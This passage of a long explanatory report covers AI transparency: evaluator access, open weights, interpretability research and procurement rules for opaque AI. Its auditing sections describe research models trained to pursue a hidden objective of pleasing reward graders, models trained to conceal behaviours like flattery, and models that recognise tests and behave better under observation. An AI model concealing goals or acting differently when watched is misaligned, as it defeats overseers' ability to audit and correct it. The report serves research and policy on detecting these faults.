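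Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators and the programmes are voluntary. Money can also weaken independence. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

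Giving evaluators confidential access still addresses many of the reasons for secrecy. Those reasons are strongest for the weights of a dangerous model. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. If its weights were public, anyone could try to train away its refusals, and OpenAI could never recall the copies. Companies have the least reason to withhold facts such as how many incidents they had last year, when they learned of each one and whom they told. These facts would be of little use to a hacker or a competitor, and companies could publish them without involving an evaluator.

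Architecture is a harder case. Companies keep it secret mainly to protect it from competitors, and Anthropic withholds it even from METR. But if some designs let a model do more hidden reasoning, an evaluator who doesn't know the design can't tell how far to trust the visible reasoning. Telling six people bound by a confidentiality agreement seems a small commercial risk by comparison, though Anthropic may reasonably fear that they will later work for a rival.

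### What open weights add

Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it without asking permission. Researchers can run it on their own computers, read its full reasoning, retrain it and measure what happens inside it. The downloaded model also stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment a year later, when a company might have withdrawn a closed model or changed it without saying so.

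The strongest models aren't available for this kind of study. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. They consider these models useful for research, but warn that people can remove their safeguards fairly easily and that a release can't be undone.

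Open-weight models also come without much of the information needed to explain them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and training code, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls unusual. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, yet they scored only 32 and 26 on the Transparency Index.

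Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to summarise loan applications, and the summaries are harsher about applicants from one town. A researcher with the weights can reproduce the fault, change the name of the town and confirm that the name makes the difference. But without the training data, she can't check whether the model learned this from old newspaper reports, an earlier lender's files or something else.

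Having the data as well would narrow the search, but she still wouldn't know how the model turns a place name into a harsher sentence. With the weights, she can experiment on the mechanism, which customers of a closed model can't do. But like the engineers of the photo-sorting phone, she can have every number and still be unable to explain the result.

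## What interpretability research can read inside a language model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that the people who build AI models do not understand how the models work. He contrasted the models with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping, but nobody writes the part of a language model that summarises a financial report. Developers choose the network's design and the training text, and a training program then adjusts billions of weights, a little at a time, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. The finished model may summarise well, but its developers can't say precisely why it picked one word over another.

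Amodei called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* disagrees, because engineers ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. But those engineers had designed every valve and piston, whereas AI developers have designed no comparable parts inside a trained model.

He announced that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults in even very advanced models. He bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years, but feared that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Researchers have learned a good deal since then, but the evidence they published in 2026 falls well short of the 2027 goal. In October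 2026, Hyperdimensional described the field as "very far from being solved".

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Units called neurons do much of this work. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. One common rule, ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

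Anyone with the weights can do this arithmetic, but finding out what the activations represent is hard. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a model represents, such as whether a text is in French. If each neuron represented one feature, they could read the model by labeling its neurons. Some neurons in early image models did work this way. Amodei describes a car detector that combined signals from wheel detectors, which had to fire below the car, with other visual signals. But when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

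Their explanation was superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network had to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list of activations, a, and then recover the original:

a = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀa + b)

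The table of weights W gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. Wᵀ measures how far the activations point in each of those directions, and b raises or lowers the threshold for reporting a feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average squared difference between y and x. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model, notes that the directions can all be at right angles if the network represents no more features than it has activations. With more features than that, some directions have to overlap.

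Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three features: French text, bridges and recipes. It can assign each one an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The French arrow points to (1, 0), the bridge arrow to (−0.5, 0.87) and the recipe arrow to (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adds the two results. In this example, b is zero.

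| What the text contains | Activations | Readings before ReLU (French, bridges, recipes) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and bridges | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the network recovers the text's contents perfectly. When two features are present, their readings fall to half their proper strength. When all three are present, as in a French recipe for a cake shaped like a bridge, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are zero.

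How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.7%. A network that gave each neuron one feature and dropped recipes would be wrong about 5% of texts. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, the two arrangements would make mistakes equally often. Most of the things people write about are rare, so training strongly favors overlapping them in a language model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the result to compression that gives up some accuracy to save space.

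Someone who watched only the first neuron would see its activation rise for French and fall for both bridges and recipes, and might conclude that the neuron was meaningless. The three features are easy to read, but only from both neurons together. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition probably occurs in real models, but were much less sure that this kind of neat geometry does.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

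In a real model, researchers have the activations but don't know the arrows or even how many there are. The sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, tries to recover them. It has two parts:

Encoder: f = ReLU(Ea + b)

Decoder: â = Df + c

The encoder turns the model's activations, a, into a much longer list, f, of feature strengths. The decoder uses f to rebuild the activations as well as it can, and the result is â. Each column of D is the arrow for one feature. E, D, b and c are numbers that training adjusts to minimise a loss:

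Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Alone, it would not produce readable features, because many lists of strengths can rebuild the same activations. In the example, the three arrows add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) lead to the same point. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of feature strength. The penalties for the two lists are 2λ and 5λ, so training favours the first, which uses only French and bridges. Researchers also fix the length of the arrows, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the arrows huge.

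The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity, but the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. When French appears alone, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.95 when the true value is 1. Larger errors occur when features appear together. If the encoder assigns French and bridges a strength of 0.5 each, as in the table, the decoder rebuilds an arrow only half as long as the real one.

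In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to extract many readable features from a one-layer language model. Researchers had earlier found that the image model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at various angles, but some angles seemed to be missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps and were not apparent from any single neuron.

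Anthropic later found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to label them. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This was good evidence that the feature affected what Claude wrote, whereas a match between the feature and texts about the bridge could have been a coincidence. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them.

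### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how a model's features work together. They replace the model's neurons with readable features from a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. For one prompt, they calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They remove the weak links and draw a diagram of what remains. To test the diagram, they change a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

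Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas feature with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the answer must end in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both results.

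When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. Claude was not necessarily lying, because it had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training had shaped its mental arithmetic separately by rewarding correct predictions. An inspector who asks a model for its reasons may therefore get a sensible explanation of a method the model did not use.

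Tracing is slow and captures only part of what happens inside the model. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable replacement predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so each diagram needed extra terms to cover what the features missed. Even for a small model, the replacement is large. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 36,864 neurons.

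### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 to test whether such methods help find faults. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the automated graders used in AI training would reward, even where their scores were wrong. The model was trained on invented documents about the graders' biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four other teams, who weren't told the objective, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

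The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but searching the training documents and probing the model's behaviour also worked. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of broad access than for the value of weights alone. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

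*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, gave a less encouraging result. It used 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about what was wrong.

| What the investigating agent could use | Hidden behaviour among its ten guesses |
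|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tool did not use the models' internals. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. Some internal tools helped with models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but not with most models trained on examples. This also weakens the evidence from the auditing game, because its model was trained on documents.

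The weakness may lie partly in the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator and found that it often didn't use a tool or failed to guess correctly from good evidence. A skilled person might do better with the same information. But if only a rare expert can interpret the output of internal tools, a regulator could not use them on hundreds of models.

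The agent in that test had no earlier version of the model to compare it with. Such a comparison can help a great deal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing the neurons of altered models with those of the originals. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked these models questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone.

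### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Internal evidence is especially useful when a model can recognise a test. A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial, but it can also recognise a test without mentioning it there.

Anthropic reported a check for this in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers looked for patterns of activation that were stronger for artificial scenarios than for realistic ones. They then repeated the safety tests with those patterns suppressed, which is like disabling Volkswagen's test check while the car is still on the rollers. In some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often than before, so the ordinary results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

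A pattern that distinguishes artificial scenarios from realistic ones might represent fiction, suspicion or bad writing, so suppressing it could make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing random patterns helps but cannot rule this out. If the results had stayed the same, the researchers might have suppressed the wrong pattern, so the check is better at revealing a problem than at showing there is none.

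In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. Anthropic has described a "J-space" inside Claude and compared it to the global workspace, a supposed system in the human brain that makes information available for many kinds of thinking. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* reports that Claude cannot reason across several steps without its J-space. An inspector might learn a lot from a state that Claude could have reported but left out of its written reasoning, such as recognising that it was being tested. A model may never be able to report some other processes. Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 suggests that its real method was one of them.

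### What the features leave out

Researchers can measure how much a sparse autoencoder misses by feeding its rebuilt activations back into the model and seeing how much worse the model performs. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had evidently left out much of what GPT-4 uses to make predictions, and its list of features could not show what the missing parts did.

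Sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in an untrained network with random weights, and researchers often can't distinguish these from a trained model's features using the usual summary scores. A readable feature is therefore not always evidence that the model learned something. The readable patterns may come partly from the text that researchers feed in.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had disappointed it in practice. To detect harmful requests from users, the team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, with the weights chosen to separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The probes worked better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team cut back its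 work on autoencoders. Later that year Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a specific safety problem and use the simplest method that makes measurable progress on it.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that sparse autoencoders also do worse than even basic alternatives on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts in a model and steer its output. These comparisons are a little unfair to autoencoders, because a probe can find only what someone has thought to label. The teams in the auditing game didn't know what they were looking for, so they could not have trained a probe for it.

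Neither method shows that an explanation is complete. If suppressing a feature changes the answer, the feature matters on that prompt, but another mechanism could produce the same answer on other prompts. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects. It seems harmless, but it could also form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A model with only 1,000 neurons has 499,500 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. According to Hyperdimensional, Chris Olah, who founded much of this field and now works at Anthropic, has suggested that much of what neural networks do may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

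### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic about neurons. He reconsidered a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote had made it the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, and round shapes suppress it.

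As a model trains, a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to related things, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another, described in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, these turned out to be "pr" words as well, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated text may be following a pattern the researcher has not recognised.

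His main figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what qualifies as a single job. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, but gives no comparable breakdown for that model.

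In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, by its most generous measure. Comparing 1.7% with 90% is misleading, as thezvi points out, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. This is a better comparison because the model is the same, although the criterion still changed.

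Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. The objection is serious because an imaginative person can find a common theme in almost any collection of pictures. The best defence is to test whether the theme predicts new cases. "V shape" does fairly well on this test, since the neuron ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell, but a theme invented after the fact might fail.

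Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind in Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second AI then used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is impressive, but many neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the second AI is wrong about 5% of passages whether or not the neuron fires on them, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

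Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied on each pass increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In their account, a neuron's strongest activations matter most and are the easiest to describe.

Other researchers soon replied. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fired for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

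In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total, to stay within the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A person who spent one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would need about 79 hours to read how the model produced a single token. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, and it had not received a reply from Goodfire when it posted.

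*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single meaning, superposition could remain elsewhere in the network. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the 6,400 neurons in each layer all write their results into a shared list of 1,600 numbers. The directions they write in can't all be at right angles, so their outputs can interfere even if each neuron responds to only one concept.

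Cammarata seems right that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and the work by Shone and Dunlap supports him. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that whole networks are now within reach. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If even 2% to 4% of the poles remained unexplained, that would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and they may not be a random selection. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the optimistic view.

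### What an inspector could certify

Suppose a regulator sends an inspector to the bank whose open-weight model wrote harsher loan summaries for applicants from one town. With the weights, modern interpretability tools and several weeks, she could support some claims about the model much better than others.

| Statement | Could she certify it? |
|---|---|
| An applicant's town affects the summary | Yes, for applications like those she tests, by changing the town and the matching feature |
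| A monitor catches 95% of requests for help with fraud | Yes, for requests like those in a test set that its developers never saw |
| The model behaves equally well when it doesn't recognise a test | Only partly, because she may have suppressed the wrong pattern |
| The model no longer knows how to write malicious software | She could disprove it by recovering the knowledge, but failing to recover it would prove little |
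| The model has no hidden objective | No |

She can certify only statements about a named behaviour in stated conditions, but these can still be valuable. If changing only the town's name changes the summary, the bank can't blame the difference on income or debt. She could also check that a repair does more than change the wording of the answers she happens to test.

She has much less evidence for a claim about everything the model might do. If she checked 3,000 randomly chosen applications and found no unfair summary, she could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. A bank that processed a million applications could still treat up to 1,000 people unfairly. A deliberately hidden fault might also depend on a phrase that never appeared in her sample. Searching the model's internals for the fault would help only if her tools could recognise it. CurveDiff, for example,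 found Volkswagen's curves but could not have found Fiat's timer.

She also could not give a refused applicant a full account of the model's reasoning. She could report that removing the town's name made the summary less harsh, but she could not claim that this was the only improper influence unless she knew she had found every influence on the summary. Rudin's argument for preferring interpretable models is strongest here, because a lawyer can read all of a published points table and see that it contains no other rule.

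AI agents could do much of the reading, as they did for Goodfire, which would make it practical to inspect millions of neurons. The inspector would then depend on descriptions written by another model that nobody fully understands. She could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of the descriptions on new text, much as election officials audit a sample of ballots. But a 95% score for individual neurons would not measure how often the agents overlooked a dangerous combination of neurons.

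In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to legally require AI companies to scan their models, because nobody could say what the law should specify. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they were using interpretability to test models before release. It still seems too early to require a general certificate of safety, but a regulator could now ask for narrower evidence, such as a model's test results with and without the internal patterns that seem to signal that it is being tested.

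## Paying for AI systems that nobody understands

Regulators usually examine an AI model after a company has built it and people have begun to rely on it. Investors, research funders and customers can ask for evidence earlier, while the company still wants their money. If they refused to pay for any system whose workings nobody can explain, they would rule out every current large language model, so in practice they have to decide what to ask for in return.

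### What companies and funders spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Nobody seems to publish a total for interpretability research, but some of the funding is public. In October 2026 the Pentagon put the American programme AI Forge at $40 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE’s Genesis Mission*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered grants for work on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, and *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* summarises the terms.

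| Source of money | Known sum | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $40 million | The period, and the share for interpretability |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years | The total |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026, partly from OpenAI and other outside funders | The share for interpretability |
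| Investment in Goodfire | $150 million in February 2026 | The share that pays for research |
| AI companies' own interpretability teams | None published | The total |

At the planned rate, the four technology companies spend $40 million about every 29 minutes. AI Forge, the Alignment Project and the Goodfire investment total roughly $226 million. Even if all of that paid for interpretability in a single year, it would be about $1 for every $3,200 of the companies' capital spending.

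The AI companies' own teams could easily outspend everyone else in the table. If they employed 500 interpretability researchers, each costing $2 million a year including computing, they would spend $1 billion, or 0.14% of the $725 billion. The headcount and cost per researcher are invented, but the real figures would have to be many times larger for the share to be more than small.

Spending on data centres is hard to compare with spending on interpretability. Data centres are also used for online shops, email and advertising, and they cost a lot because chips and buildings are expensive. Interpretability mostly needs skilled people, who are scarce, and some useful experiments can be run on small open models. Ten times the money might not produce ten times the discoveries, so the current spending ratio doesn't show how much interpretability should get.

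The Genesis Mission, another federal programme, is a somewhat closer comparison. It applies AI to scientific research and is to receive more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is at least 125 times the sum for AI Forge.

### AI Forge

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched AI Forge in June 2026, working with the government's AI standards centre, CAISI. They want universities to work on problems that matter for national security but that companies neglect because, as NSF put it, the work lacks immediate commercial applications.

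A guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*, set out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The five on interpretability were to:

- find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, well enough to predict failures;
- trace a failure that builds up over many steps, without access to the model's internals;
- automate explanations and keep checking that they are true;
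- follow an AI agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools;
- evaluate AI-produced science that goes beyond human expertise.

The programme therefore uses "interpretability" broadly. The term can cover work that doesn't examine a model's neurons, such as using an agent's logs to trace a failure that developed over many steps, or repeating an experiment to check a scientific result.

DARPA's programme manager told universities to expect $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to a year (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). The agency expected to make several awards a year (Intelligence Community News, *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*). The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead (GovSignals, *About AI Forge*). At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects, perhaps nine of them on interpretability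 if the three areas shared the money equally.

Some of the terms are generous. Computing doesn't count towards the main budget estimate, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences so other researchers can use them. But each university could submit only one proposal, so those with several strong groups had to choose between them.

The first round has closed, and the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. For the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, two of them on interpretability. The programme has moved checking scientific results to a new area called assurance. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards yet. A one-year project starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2027, the year by which Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably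 detect most model problems.

DARPA also hypothesises that the research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. If so, AI Forge could increase reliance on these systems as well as understanding of them. That would be a good result if the new methods work, but methods that only partly work could give officials too much confidence in the systems.

### A price for not understanding

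Much of AI Forge resembles a proposal made in 2025 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo. It recommended that the government:

1. make interpretability a national research priority and pay for it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results;
2. sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, to look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes work and repair them;
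3. prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI, especially for high-stakes uses.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, covered the first recommendation and part of the second. It called for the programme that became AI Forge, for interpretability to be a priority in the next national research plan, and for events where academics would test AI systems for transparency and security. It did not adopt the third recommendation. Its main condition for buying language models was that they be free from "top-down ideological bias", which has little to do with whether anyone can explain how they work.

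The Federation proposed counting a lack of understanding as a cost when purchasing AI systems. For example, an agency might be choosing between an opaque system for $10 million and an interpretable one for $11 million. Officials estimate that a serious fault nobody can diagnose would cost $40 million. If the opaque system is 5 percentage points more likely to have such a fault, they add $2 million to its price and buy the interpretable one. They would buy the opaque one if the difference were below 2.5 points, because the added cost would then be less than the $1 million gap in price.

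Nobody can currently estimate that probability precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 2.5 points. The Federation concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is also hard, and hopes that research will make it easier. Until then, the method is most useful where the choice is clear, such as between an opaque model and a published formula that predicts equally well. Rudin's argument for interpretable models applies directly to such purchases.

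### What public buyers can ask for now

| | Documents | Access for checking | Explaining a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | For language models, a usage policy, user guidance and a summary of the model, system or data | Outside testing is acceptable if the agency can't see the model | Human review and appeal, where appropriate, for high-impact uses |
| UK central government | A public record of tools that significantly influence decisions about people | Depends on the contract | Guidance favours explainable systems |
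| European Union | Technical documents, instructions and logs for high-risk systems | Regulators have legal powers, and buyers can add their own by contract | A legal right in some high-risk cases |

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. An agency without access to the code, model or data can send the system questions and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. Later rules for buying language models discourage agencies from demanding the weights. This approach is workable for buying commercial products, but it relies on tests that a model may detect.

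Britain's 2020 guidelines on buying AI told officials to avoid "black box" algorithms and dependence on one supplier, but guidelines give buyers no rights. Departments have also been slow to publish records of the algorithms they use. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. In many cases, it lets people seriously affected by a high-risk system ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duties on suppliers of high-risk systems will start later than planned, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Public bodies that don't want to wait can use voluntary model contract clauses, which experts updated in 2025 and the European Commission hosts.

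### One clause in practice

One of those clauses requires the supplier to help the buyer explain how the system reached a particular result. The explanation must cover at least the main factors and what change to the input would have produced a different result.

Suppose a council buys software that recommends which housing applicants should get urgent help. The supplier built it on a closed model from an AI company. The software rates a woman with two children as low priority, and she asks why.

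Under the clause, the council can ask the supplier for the information the software received, the instructions given to the model, the model's version and its answer. The supplier can also run her application again with one fact changed. If she becomes a high priority when "staying with a friend" is changed to "no fixed address", her adviser has something specific to challenge.

The supplier can't hand over the model's weights or its raw chain of thought, because the AI company has those and the council has no contract with that company. The Post Office similarly argued that the Known Error Log belonged to Fujitsu. The council therefore needs a further term requiring the supplier to get the necessary records and test access from the AI company. The council should also require the same version of the model to stay available until the time for appeals has passed, since companies often withdraw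 old models.

The clause needs a remedy too. The European clauses are meant to be attached to a larger contract and leave matters such as payment and liability to it. The council might write something like this:

1. The supplier must provide the records and repeat tests within ten working days.
2. If it doesn't, a council officer decides the case again without the software, and the supplier pays for the officer's time.
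3. After 30 days, the council may withhold the monthly fee.
4. After three refusals in a year, the council may end the contract, and the supplier pays the cost of moving to another system.

The second step matters most to the applicant, who would otherwise wait while two organisations argued. The fourth has an American precedent in a July 2025 executive order, which makes suppliers of language models pay for removing them if an agency ends the contract because the supplier broke its terms. That order, however, is about political bias.

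A council can't use a contract to get knowledge that nobody has. The repeat test shows that the woman's accommodation mattered, but not what else did. A supplier that promised a complete explanation would be promising too much, and the council would have trouble enforcing the promise.

### Why ask before paying

A buyer has the most influence before it depends on the product. A council choosing among five suppliers can reject one that won't keep records. Three years later, when the council's staff have learned the software and its old system is gone, insisting on records may be too expensive. The Post Office couldn't explain its own accounts without Fujitsu, so it was in a weak position to threaten to leave.

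In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. This was a good deal for taxpayers in the first year. It was also the best time for agencies to ask about audits, although an agency paying only $1 couldn't put pressure on a supplier by withholding its fee.

The other argument is that the people who choose a system often don't bear the losses its faults cause. Subpostmasters used their savings to cover shortfalls that Horizon had falsely reported, and some went to prison. The public later paid for most of the compensation. If a supplier keeps its fee when a faulty decision causes a benefit claimant to lose her home, it has too little reason to spend money on finding the fault. Conditions such as requiring the supplier to pay for a new decision move some of the cost back to it.

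This case is strongest for large public buyers. A single town has little influence over OpenAI, but hundreds of towns using the same clause would have more. Investors could also ask for evidence, but a popular company can probably replace a demanding 2% investor with a less demanding one. Investors profit if sales grow, so they may want only enough understanding to avoid lawsuits and embarrassing failures.

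### How well the drug comparison works

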